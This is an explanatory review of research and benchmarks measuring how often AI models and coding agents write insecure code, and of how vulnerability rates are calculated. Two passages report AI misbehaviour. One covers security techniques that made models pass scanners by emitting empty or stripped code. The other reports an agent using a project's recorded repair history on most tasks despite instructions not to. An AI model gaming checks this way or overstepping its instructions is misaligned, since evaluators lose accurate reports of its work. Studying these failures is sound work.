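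The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Sandoval's participants worked with pointers and arrays in C, where programmers manage memory themselves, and Morkonda and colleagues doubt that the result applies to other tasks or languages. Perry's tasks included encrypting text and writing to a database. Pointer mistakes often crash a program, so a programmer may notice them with or without an assistant. A weak cipher encrypts and decrypts text just as a strong one does, so a programmer who accepts one from the assistant may never find out that it is weak. The lack of a significant difference in Sandoval's study also doesn't prove that the assistant had no effect.

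Neither study says much about present-day agents. The assistants were far weaker, and a person decided which suggestions to keep.

### What a person can do before delivering

The password experiments show that not mentioning security led people to write insecure code even without AI, so the problem predates coding agents. They don't provide a human failure rate to compare with an agent's, because they cover only one task with one default requirement and don't show how often a developer correctly guesses who a client wants to have access to a document.

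A human developer can ask the client about security requirements, but few of the freelancers did so in time. One who had received no security instruction asked whether to store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before the researchers could reply. Ten freelancers said that the client's task description should include security requirements, including some whose description had explicitly asked for secure storage.

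A short exchange with the client still helped. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers they asked, 12 switched to hashing, three chose reversible encryption and three chose Base64. The median time for the change was just over three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for €20 more.

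The client in this experiment knew enough to look in the database. Naiakshina and colleagues note that clients without a technical background rarely ask for security. Such clients depend on the developer to raise the subject, and many people who use vibe coding are in the same position.

An agent can also ask its user. But when it runs unattended, there may be nobody to answer, and it has to choose for itself or stop work. An employee who builds the expenses page may already know from working at the company whether everyone is allowed to see the figures. A freelancer would have to ask, and so would an agent unless the project's files contain the answer.

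The researchers scripted their answers to such questions. If a freelancer asked whether to store passwords securely, they answered "Yes, please!", and if a freelancer asked about a particular method, they left the choice to the freelancer. An evaluation of coding agents could similarly include a simulated client with a fixed policy that it reveals only when asked. The evaluator could then distinguish an agent that never asked about guest access from one that asked but still implemented it incorrectly.

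## How are vulnerability rates in generated code measured?

Naiakshina and her colleagues could read every freelancer's password code. A study of language models may produce hundreds of thousands of programs, so it needs a faster oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a program is vulnerable. It also needs tasks on which a model might write vulnerable code. The measured vulnerability rate depends on both the tasks and the oracle, and the choice of oracle alone can change it by a factor of four. In the studies described here, models write a snippet, a function or a single file, whereas in later benchmarks an agent works on a whole codebase.

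### Copilot and the 40% figure

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, then a new code completion tool. Copilot generated 1,689 programs across 89 scenarios, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. The model behind that version of Copilot is long obsolete, but later benchmarks still use much of the method.

For the main part of their study, Pearce and colleagues took MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, dropped seven that their set-up could not test, and wrote three scenarios for each of the rest. Each scenario is an unfinished program that a naive programmer could complete with code that works but contains the target weakness. Many were based on textbook examples from MITRE's catalogue or the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each scenario. Of the 1,084 that compiled,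 477 (44%) had the target weakness. The share was higher in C (50%) than in Python (38%).

In one scenario, the task was to write Python code that safely unpacks a tar archive, nearly the same task as the zip importer in the earlier example. All seven valid completions could write files from an archive outside the destination folder.

The 40% therefore applies to situations that the researchers chose because a particular mistake was likely. Most code offers fewer opportunities for such mistakes. But the figure isn't an upper limit, because Pearce and colleagues counted only the targeted weakness in each situation, and many of the programs had others. They also didn't check whether the code worked. If Copilot built an unsafe database query but stopped before sending it, the completion counted as not vulnerable.

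Some scenarios also assumed a security policy. For example, a login page counted as vulnerable if its error message revealed whether the username or the password was wrong. Whether that matters depends on the site, as with Django's password check.

### Static analysers, reviewers and attacks

Pearce and colleagues judged most completions with CodeQL and the rest by hand. CodeQL checks code against rules, each describing a pattern that tends to be unsafe. This is fast, but a rule only matches the forms of a mistake that its author thought of.

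*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a CodeQL rule misclassifying code. A program has to check that a web address belongs to a trusted site. A common mistake is to check only how the address ends, which would accept `evil-example.com` because it ends in `example.com`. The CodeQL rule for this mistake looks for a few specific text comparisons. It flagged two insecure versions of the check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and wrongly flagged a secure one.

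Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, compared static analysis with manual review on the same code. They gave Copilot 130 Python prompts, each designed around one weakness, and collected one answer per prompt. CodeQL reported the target weakness in 24 answers (18.46%) and Bandit, another static analyser, in 14 (10.77%). Siddiq and Santos then read the code and found the weakness in 96 answers (73.84%).

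Part of that difference may come from labelling. An alarm counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's, but CWE entries overlap, so an analyser could find the right flaw and report it under a related number. The manual reviewers knew which weakness to look for, which made it easier to find but may also have led them to report it where it didn't exist.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested how well three static analysers and two language models detect vulnerabilities. The table gives the results for 42 programs that the researchers also checked by hand, half of which were vulnerable.

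| Oracle | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts could not separate vulnerable programs from safe ones. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. In a larger set of programs from a single model, the measured vulnerability rate for the same programs was 1% with CodeQL, 25% with Bandit and 35% with Bearer.

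An attack test checks only the program's behaviour, so it doesn't matter how the programmer wrote the mistake. But the test covers only the attacks its author included. Suppose an importer deletes every `../` from the names in an archive. It would block an attack with `../../app/settings.py`, but not one with `....//....//app/settings.py`, because deleting each `../` from that name leaves `../../app/settings.py`.

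Attack tests also need a program that runs, so they can't be used on many collections of code fragments. Fragments can cause problems for static analysers too. Peng and colleagues found that the static analyser in CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, still flagged only 562 of the 1,916 samples that the benchmark listed as vulnerable, partly because of syntax errors and missing dependencies.

### Code that is secure because it does nothing

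A function can pass a security check because it is empty. Dai and colleagues saw this happen when they studied four techniques for making models write more secure code. In one task, a model had to create files containing random numbers. Its first version worked but put unchecked input into file paths. When the researchers applied CodeGuard+, which steers the model towards secure code as it writes, the model produced only the import statements and the function's first line, and this output counted as secure.

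Dai and colleagues looked at cases where a technique had turned insecure, working code into code that passed the scanners but no longer worked. PromSec, which keeps revising the prompt until a scanner finds nothing, had simply removed the vulnerable code in 92% of its 63 cases. SVEN, which retrains the model, had done so in 75% of its 69 cases. A few of the remaining outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

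If a study reported only a security score, PromSec would look like an improvement. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5's programs that passed Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed those tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

Earlier evaluations of such techniques tested functionality and security on separate sets of tasks. The functionality tasks were usually algorithmic exercises with no files, databases or users to protect, so a model could learn to avoid anything that looks security-sensitive and still score well on both sets. Researchers can only detect this by testing both properties on the same program.

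### CWEval's paired tests

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, does this for 119 small tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 weaknesses. Each task describes a function and its inputs and outputs but doesn't mention security. The description must still make the security problem visible, for instance by saying that a value comes from a user.

Each task has two sets of tests. The functional tests compare outputs with expected values. The security tests check for harmful effects, such as the program hanging on a crafted input, reading memory out of bounds or changing data it should leave alone.

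To check the tests, Peng and colleagues wrote at least two solutions to every task. The insecure solution has to pass all the functional tests and fail at least one security test, which shows that a programmer could plausibly accept code with this flaw. The secure solution has to pass both sets of tests, which shows that code can provide all the requested functionality without the flaw.

SafeCoder is a technique that retrains a model on secure and insecure code examples. In its developers' separate tests, it made CodeLlama-7B more secure without making it less capable. But on CWEval, it reduced the share of programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%.

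### What 380,800 programs show

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) used CWEval to compare three successive versions of each of seven model families. The Google and OpenAI families are proprietary, and the other five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. The study covers 32 models, including smaller and cheaper versions of some flagships. Each model attempted each of the 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

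Its measures build on two simpler ones. The functional pass rate *F* is the share of attempts that pass the functional tests. The joint pass rate *J* is the share of all attempts that pass both the functional and the security tests. Then:

gap = *F* − *J*

conditional vulnerability rate = (*F* − *J*) / *F*

The gap is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, which is closer to what a user wants to know after finding that a program works. Santos de Moura and colleagues report the gap for whole models and the conditional rate for individual weaknesses and languages.

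At one attempt per task, the gap for the newest flagship models ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model family closed it. The two measures can give quite different results for the same model, as they do for Google's flagships. The joint and conditional rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro can be calculated from its functional pass rate and its gap.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap | Conditional vulnerability rate |
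|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The gap hardly changed, and the difference is not statistically significant. Although the insecure share of Google's working code fell by a third, the gap stayed wide because the newer model produced more working code, and some of the additional code was insecure.

The study also reports results for 50 attempts, where a task counts as solved if at least one attempt passes. If *b* of a model's *n* recorded attempts at a task pass both sets of tests, the chance that *k* of them include at least one such pass is:

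1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A model that succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts scores 5% at one attempt and 97% at 50. The 97% shows that the model can write a secure solution, but the 5% is the figure that applies to someone who accepts the first program that works.

Santos de Moura and colleagues adopted the method of *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, but their results partly contradict it. *Smarter, but Not Safer* followed 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families on the same benchmark and found that the gap narrowed for the two proprietary families but not for Llama. In the later study, whose sample includes five other open-weight families, the gap narrowed significantly in every family by its newest version, at one attempt, at 50, or at both. The joint pass rate at one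 attempt also rose in every family, so the newer models are safer in absolute terms.

Models barely improved on two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting. Log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log. A typical Python solution wrote `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to the log without removing line breaks from the message, so a message containing a line break could add a second entry that looked genuine. In HTTP response splitting, an attacker inserts line breaks into the headers that a web server sends with a page, which can give the attacker control over the page itself. Nearly all working solutions to these tasks were insecure in every model family, except that OpenAI's models made progress on response splitting. More than half of GPT-5's working solutions to those tasks were secure, but its successor lost part of that gain. Both weaknesses can be fixed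 in a single step, so a lack of ability seems an unlikely explanation.

Server-side request forgery, where a user makes the server fetch an address that it shouldn't, improved in every family.

Other weaknesses got worse in newer models. When a task involved searching a text for a user's search term, older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treated the term as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can write to take extremely long to evaluate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so these regressions may reflect particular tasks more than the weakness in general.

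Results also depended on the functions available in each language and the code included in the prompt. In Python, 80% of working solutions that loaded YAML data were insecure, mostly because they used the unsafe loader that the prompt imported. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none were. For archive extraction, solutions in C and C++ copied an example from the prompt that didn't check paths, and Python solutions called the standard unpacking function without its safety filter. Go solutions had no example or standard unpacking function to rely on, and most included a path check.

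### Why Veracode's average stays flat

In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed the security check on 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. The best of the new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, and more than half scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in convincing people that AI-written code needs scanning. But its method is public, and its results are compatible with those from CWEval.

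Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages. The model fills in the missing part of a function, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the result for the weakness the task targets. Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it works. Veracode acknowledges that a model could pass by leaving out the requested database query, but found this "extremely rare" in a small manual check.

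Pass rates vary widely by weakness. In 2026, the pass rate was 87% for choosing a sound cryptographic algorithm and 83% for avoiding SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a page runs code that an attacker has submitted as text, and 12% for log injection. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, yet these four rates average about 49%, so the overall rate of 56% must come from a different set of models or a different weighting.

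Models score near the top of the scale on half of Veracode's tasks and near the bottom on the other half, so the average will barely move unless they improve on the low-scoring half. A model that never made a mistake with SQL or cryptography, but only matched today's average on the other two vulnerability types, would score about 57%. The average would not reflect progress on server-side request forgery, because Veracode doesn't test for it.

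The two studies also count different things. The joint pass rate rises when more code works, even if the working code is no more secure than before, while Veracode's pass rate doesn't count gains in functionality. For Google's flagship models, the joint rate rose from 38% to 66%. It would have reached 52% even if the secure share of their working code had not changed, so about half of the rise came from better functionality.

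Some of the improvement on CWEval may also be illusory, because most of the models in the longitudinal study are newer than the benchmark and may have seen its tasks in training. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that this exposure could inflate the measured progress but can't explain why log injection remained unsolved.

Veracode attributes the low pass rates on cross-site scripting and log injection to missing context. Its tasks show only one function, so the model often can't tell whether a variable contains a user's text or something harmless. With SQL and cryptography, the secure version is right either way. CWEval's results support this explanation for cross-site scripting. Its task descriptions are supposed to make such risks visible, and none of the working solutions that OpenAI's newest flagship model wrote for its cross-site scripting tasks were insecure. The explanation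 fits log injection less well, because the models failed on that in CWEval too.

The studies also agree that OpenAI's models improved with GPT-5 and that a later model did no better. In Veracode's tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini reached 70% and 72% in 2025, well above earlier models, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than both a year later. On CWEval, OpenAI's gap fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o to about 0.10 with GPT-5, and was 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

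Both studies measured models on their own. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) specifies that the tests used "raw models", without agents, extra tools or human review. Santos de Moura and colleagues chose single functions to separate the model's performance from that of the surrounding software. Neither set of rates therefore includes the effect of an agent testing and revising its own code.

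## How often do agents write insecure code when the request does not mention security?

Unlike the models that Veracode and Santos de Moura et al. tested, a coding agent can revise its code and often works inside a project with hundreds of files. Several research teams have built agent benchmarks from vulnerabilities in real software. On one set of tasks, about 80% of the working solutions from a leading 2025 agent were insecure, compared with 55% to 60% for the best agents of September 2026.

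### How a SusVibes task is built

SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, turns repaired vulnerabilities into feature requests. One task comes from Buildbot, a program that automatically builds and tests software. After a login or logout, Buildbot's web interface redirects the user to an address that can come from the link they clicked. An early version copied this address directly into the response headers, so an attacker could hide a line break in a link and add a header after it, such as one that sets a cookie of their choosing. This weakness, called HTTP response splitting, is one of the two on which models barely improved in CWEval. Buildbot's developers fixed it by cutting the address off at the first line break.

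To make a task from a repair like this, Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take the commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that repaired the vulnerability, and separate its changes to the program from its changes to the tests.
2. They step back to the version just before the repair, in which the feature works but is vulnerable.
3. An agent deletes the whole feature from that version. In Buildbot, this is the code that handles redirects.
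4. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, under instructions not to mention security. A third agent checks that the request accounts for every line of the repaired version. If it doesn't, the process starts again with a larger deletion.
5. The tests from before the repair become the functional tests, and the tests that the developers added with the repair become the security tests.

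The second agent sees only the vulnerable code, so it can't reveal the repair. Zhao and colleagues also run both sets of tests on the old versions. The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version has to pass both.

The 186 tasks come from 100 Python projects and were selected from about 20,000 records of repairs. Most records were excluded because the project was not in Python or the repair had no tests. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution edits 175 lines.

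In the main SusVibes experiment, however, the agents also received a general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The results therefore apply to agents that had a vague hint about security, which most vibe coders wouldn't give.

### Three rates from one result

Zhao and colleagues combined three agent programs with four models and gave each combination one attempt per task. SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, had the highest functional pass rate, 57.0%, when run with Claude Sonnet 4. That combination's joint pass rate was 11.8%. At least three different rates can be calculated from these two numbers.

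| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working solutions that are insecure | (57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 | 79.3% |
| Tasks that end with working but insecure code | 57.0 − 11.8 | 45.2% |
| Tasks not solved securely | 100 − 11.8 | 88.2% |

The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working solutions that were vulnerable, is 79.3%. The gap, which is the share of all tasks on which the code worked but was vulnerable, is 45.2%. The gap is useful to someone who sends an agent many requests and wants to know how many will introduce a vulnerability. The agent failed to deliver a working, secure feature on 88.2% of tasks, but this isn't a vulnerability rate because it includes the 43.0% of tasks on which the code didn't work.

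The share of code that fails functional or security tests is sometimes mistaken for the share that is vulnerable. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, ranks commercial agents on SusVibes tasks. When it launched the ranking in April 2026, Compagna (2026) wrote in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that about 83% of the code from the best agents contains vulnerabilities. The highest joint pass rate was then 17.3%, so the 83% appears to be everything else, including code that failed the functional tests. The agent with that joint pass rate had a functional pass rate of 62.6%, so 72% of its working solutions were insecure.

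The choice of rate can also reverse a comparison between models. In SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 6.5% of the SusVibes tasks securely, little more than half of Claude's share. Its code seldom worked, but just under two thirds of its working solutions were insecure, compared with 79.3% of Claude's. Gemini might have looked better on this second rate only because it completed the easier tasks, so Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks that all four had completed. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini's solutions and 18.3% of Claude's were secure, averaged over the three agent programs.

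### One vulnerability, three sizes of task

Wu and colleagues published the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench) in October 2026. Their main runs included no security reminder, so they are better evidence about unprompted security than SusVibes.

LSCBench uses 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records, and security experts built the other 35 as Java applications around flaws they had seen in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability yields three tasks. In the function task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, a median of about 94 lines. In the file task, it rewrites the affected files in full, a median of 480 lines. In the repository task, it rebuilds a whole section of the project from a written description, a median of 2,480 lines. A few tasks are far larger. The repository task covers the entire project for 68 of the 150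 vulnerabilities. For the rest, the agent rebuilds only the code around the flaw, mostly because the projects were too big.

The agents could build, run and test their code, but they had no internet access and could not see the grading tests. The table's last column gives the share of vulnerabilities that a model avoided in all three tasks while also passing the functional tests.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate | Secure at all three sizes |
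|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 2.0% |

GLM-5.3 wrote code that was both working and secure more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but only because more of its code worked. The two models' working solutions were insecure equally often. Kimi-K3 completed as many tasks as Claude Fable 5, but far more of its solutions were vulnerable to attack.

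Claude Fable 5 avoided 18 vulnerabilities (12%) at all three sizes and another 39 at only one or two, which Wu and colleagues rightly present as a sign of inconsistency. But if its successes at each size had been independent, it would have avoided fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities at all three (22.0% × 26.7% × 26.7%). The model therefore seems to avoid a small group of vulnerabilities reliably and the rest by chance or not at all. It is hard to tell how much chance contributed, because each model attempted each task only once.

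The models also succeeded on different tasks. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models produced a working, secure solution, but all six did so for only 19. None did so for the other 252.

Letting the agents keep working on their code did little to make it more secure. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns (steps in which the agent reads, edits or runs something) and had the highest joint pass rate. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and had lower joint pass rates. For a given model and task size, secure solutions mostly took about as long as solutions that worked but were insecure. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, whose secure solutions took markedly longer on the repository tasks.

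### Why larger tasks did not lower security

SusVibes provides limited evidence that agents forget more protections when they have thousands of lines to write. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 securely solved 15.4% of the tasks whose reference solution edits a single file, but only 3.0% of those whose solution edits more than two. However, the small and large tasks involve different vulnerabilities, and only 33 tasks edit more than two files. Claude's code worked on ten of those 33 and was secure on one.

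LSCBench allows a better comparison because the vulnerability stays the same while the task grows. The figures below are averages over the six models.

| Task size | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 93% | 22% | 77% |
| File | 88% | 19% | 78% |
| Repository | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Agents produced working code less often on larger tasks, but the code that worked was no less secure. In Wu and colleagues' detailed figures, the joint pass rate rose from function-level to repository-level tasks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, and fell for the other three models, by almost seven points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the paper says it was flat or rising for every model. The conditional vulnerability rate is better evidence that working code was no less secure on larger tasks, since it fell for five of the models and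 rose by only about one point for DeepSeek.

Any tendency of the agents to complete only those large tasks that were also easy to secure explains little of the result. Wu and colleagues looked separately at the vulnerabilities for which a model passed the functional tests at all three sizes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure share of these rose from 20.5% at the function size to 33.3% at the repository size, and no model's share fell by more than a percentage point.

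Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap may push the agent towards the original mistake. An agent that fills in one function has to fit it to the functions that call it, which were written to suit the vulnerable version. An agent that rebuilds the whole module decides how data moves through it and where to check that data. Three of the models had their lowest joint pass rate on the file tasks, where the agent has neither the old function's outline nor the freedom to redesign the module.

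The wording of the tasks could also have contributed. Function tasks have the most detailed descriptions and repository tasks the least detailed, and Wu and colleagues did not vary task type and level of detail separately. A detailed description of what a vulnerable function does may lead an agent to reproduce it, even though reviewers checked that no sentence required the flaw.

The result also covers only one vulnerability per task, because the security tests replay attacks on the historical flaw. LSCBench shows that agents were no more likely to repeat a known flaw when they wrote more code, but an agent that writes 2,480 lines has many more places to make other mistakes than one that writes 94. The result therefore can't show that a large piece of agent-written code has as few vulnerabilities as a small one.

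### Whole servers and original mistakes

SusVibes and most LSCBench tasks give the agent much of an existing project, and Deng and colleagues object to this in benchmarks of vibe coding. *BaxBench* (2025), by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, is closer to building a new application, because the model writes the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks combine 28 server descriptions with 14 programming frameworks. Attacks that experts wrote in advance run automatically against the finished server. For an application that converts zip files, the tests check whether an attacker can read secrets or change files on the server, according to Wu and colleagues.

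According to the results summary on the *BaxBench* website, 62% of the best model's solutions were incorrect or insecure, so 38% were both correct and secure. On average, about half of the correct solutions were insecure. These figures date from early 2026 at the latest, and BaxBench was designed for models, not for agents that can test and revise their code. They are still useful for comparison because they show a high vulnerability rate in code that was not added to an already flawed project.

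In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the agent in the position of the developer who made the original mistake. They search the project's history for the change that introduced the vulnerability, and give the agent the version just before that change, along with the requirement the developer was working on. SusVibes starts from the last version before a repair, when the project may have changed a great deal since the flaw was introduced. For each *SecureVibeBench* task, a working attack has to fail on the version the agent receives, succeed after the developer's change, and fail again after the repair. This condition is strict, and of the 4,993 vulnerabilities collected, 105 became tasks, all in C or C++.

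Chen and colleagues tested five agent programs with five models, and the best combination produced working, secure code on 23.8% of the tasks. They also used static analysis, which can detect flaws other than the historical one. The 23.8% is not evidence that agents are more careful than human developers, even though both start from the same code and the same requirement, because the benchmark includes only tasks that the developers failed.

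Pass rates are higher on *SecRepoBench*, where the agent completes a partly written feature in an existing project. On its leaderboard, the agent program OpenHands with OpenAI's o3 has a functional pass rate of 76.4% and a joint pass rate of 53.5%, so 30% of its working solutions were insecure. Newer models can't be the reason for the better result, because OpenAI released o3 in 2025, more than a year before LSCBench appeared. The task format doesn't explain it either, because the function tasks in LSCBench also ask for a missing piece of a project, and 77% of the working solutions to those tasks were insecure.

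### What changed by September 2026

Endor Labs has run the same tasks on one model after another, so its ranking is the best available record of the trend. The ranking uses the original 200-task version of SusVibes, minus about 20 tasks whose tests require details no one could reasonably guess. As in the original study, the agents receive a general instruction to follow good security practice. Compagna first repeated four of the earlier experiments and got similar results. For example, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.0% functional and 7.5% joint, compared with 61.0% and 10.5% in the early version of the SusVibes paper.

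The table covers Anthropic's models in Claude Code, the company's own agent program. The first three rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* as it stood in June 2026, and the rest come from Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Model in Claude Code | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Working but insecure, of all tasks | Conditional vulnerability rate |
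|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 57% |

In April 2026, Compagna concluded that agents were getting much better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. The first two rows support this, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but its working code was insecure just as often. By September the conclusion was out of date, because the joint pass rate had risen to six times that of Claude Sonnet 4 and the conditional vulnerability rate had fallen by 30 points.

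OpenAI's models improved similarly. In Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a functional score of 82.1% and a joint score of 34.1% in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 67.6% and 20.1%.

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code that worked but was insecure on half of all tasks, a larger share than Claude Sonnet 4, because much more of its code worked. A user who keeps whatever passes the functional tests could therefore end up with more vulnerabilities than in 2025, along with many more secure features.

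Claude Fable 5.1 also leads Claude Opus 5 because more of its code works. The secure share of its working code was 42.9%, compared with 43.9% for Opus 5. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, notes that GPT-6 Astra had a similar share, 41.5%, and suggests that the similarity reflects the problem more than any one model. Three similar results can't show that, and the previous generation's shares were also similar, at around 30%, before the figure rose.

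Haynes makes a stronger argument about cost. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure, and a user who can't tell which are secure has to review all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, while the agent's entire run cost $672. Endor Labs sells an alternative to such reviews, but the calculation holds for anyone who has to read the code.

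One task that only Claude Fable 5.1 solved securely is an example of the improvement. Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, has a web address that returns its error log. The original developers had served the log as an ordinary static file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. Before writing anything, the agent read the project's login and static-file code, noticed that static files bypass the login check, and put the log behind the check. The general reminder about security did not cover who may read the log, so the agent worked that out from how the project protected its other pages.

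Differences of a few points between agents mean little, because several other things move the scores as much:

- **The agent program.** In Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), the same Claude Fable 5 that scored 19.6% in Claude Code reached 29% in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.
- **Known repairs.** The repairs are public, and agents can look them up or remember them from training. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used the project's recorded history on 163 of 200 tasks despite instructions not to. Endor Labs uses a language model to judge suspicious cases and gives no credit for those it confirms. If remembered repairs counted, Claude Opus 5 would lead with 46.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.3%.
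- **Later corrections.** The listed joint pass rate for one run of GPT-5.4 in March 2026 went from 17.3% in April to 21.8% in June. Endor Labs has also published both 37.4% and 36.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of one task.

None of these is large enough to account for a rise from 6% to 37%, so the newer models do write secure code more often on these tasks. LSCBench has no results for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so its top score of 25.1% probably understates what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

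Conditional vulnerability rates on the SusVibes tasks and LSCBench are close for the models tested on both. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 70% on the SusVibes tasks and 72% on LSCBench, even though the SusVibes tasks are all in Python and included a security reminder, while LSCBench covers seven languages and included no reminder. Of all the same model's attempts, 47.5% on the SusVibes tasks and 64.4% on LSCBench worked but were insecure, compared with only 13% on CWEval. CWEval consists of short functions, while the other two consist of features that professional developers had already got wrong.

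## Where do the benchmarks get their standard of security?

SusVibes and LSCBench count code as insecure when it fails security tests that the agent never saw. Such tests usually come from a reference fix (the historical patch that removed a vulnerability) or from an expert-written attack. They give the evaluator something definite to check, but judging the agent by them is fair only if the request implied what they require. Benchmark designers follow opposite rules on that point.

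### What a hidden test can establish

Every SusVibes security test must fail on the version before the repair and pass on the version after it, so the tests detect a definite difference in behaviour. To catch tests that only match text from the repair, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which doesn't change how the program runs, and kept a test suite only if this decoy failed it. Zeller's objection to judging programs without a specification has less force here because the benchmarks have a standard that anyone with the tests can apply again.

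Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, rank the evidence for a vulnerability by how much of it must be taken on trust. A CWE label shows only that somebody assigned a category. A patch shows that an authorised developer changed the code to address a problem, though some of the changed lines may be unrelated to security. A working attack shows that the harmful behaviour can occur in the tested environment.

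But even a working attack shows only what the code does, and an evaluator also has to know that the owner would object to it. Wu and colleagues deliberately removed that information from the LSCBench task descriptions. A language model with access to the repair rewrote every sentence that required the vulnerable behaviour or gave away the repair, until the description was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. Security experts then checked the result. The vulnerable code therefore satisfies the whole description, and an agent that fails the security tests has broken a requirement that the description leaves out.

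### Does a request for a password check imply equal response times?

Django's password check is a good test of how far an unstated requirement can extend. The agent's version replied too quickly when an account had no usable password. The repaired version runs a fake check for such accounts so the reply takes about as long as usual.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model check that each request covers its repair. A line of the repair counted as covered if it was a "reasonable inference" from the request, and the fake check in Django's repair passed by that standard.

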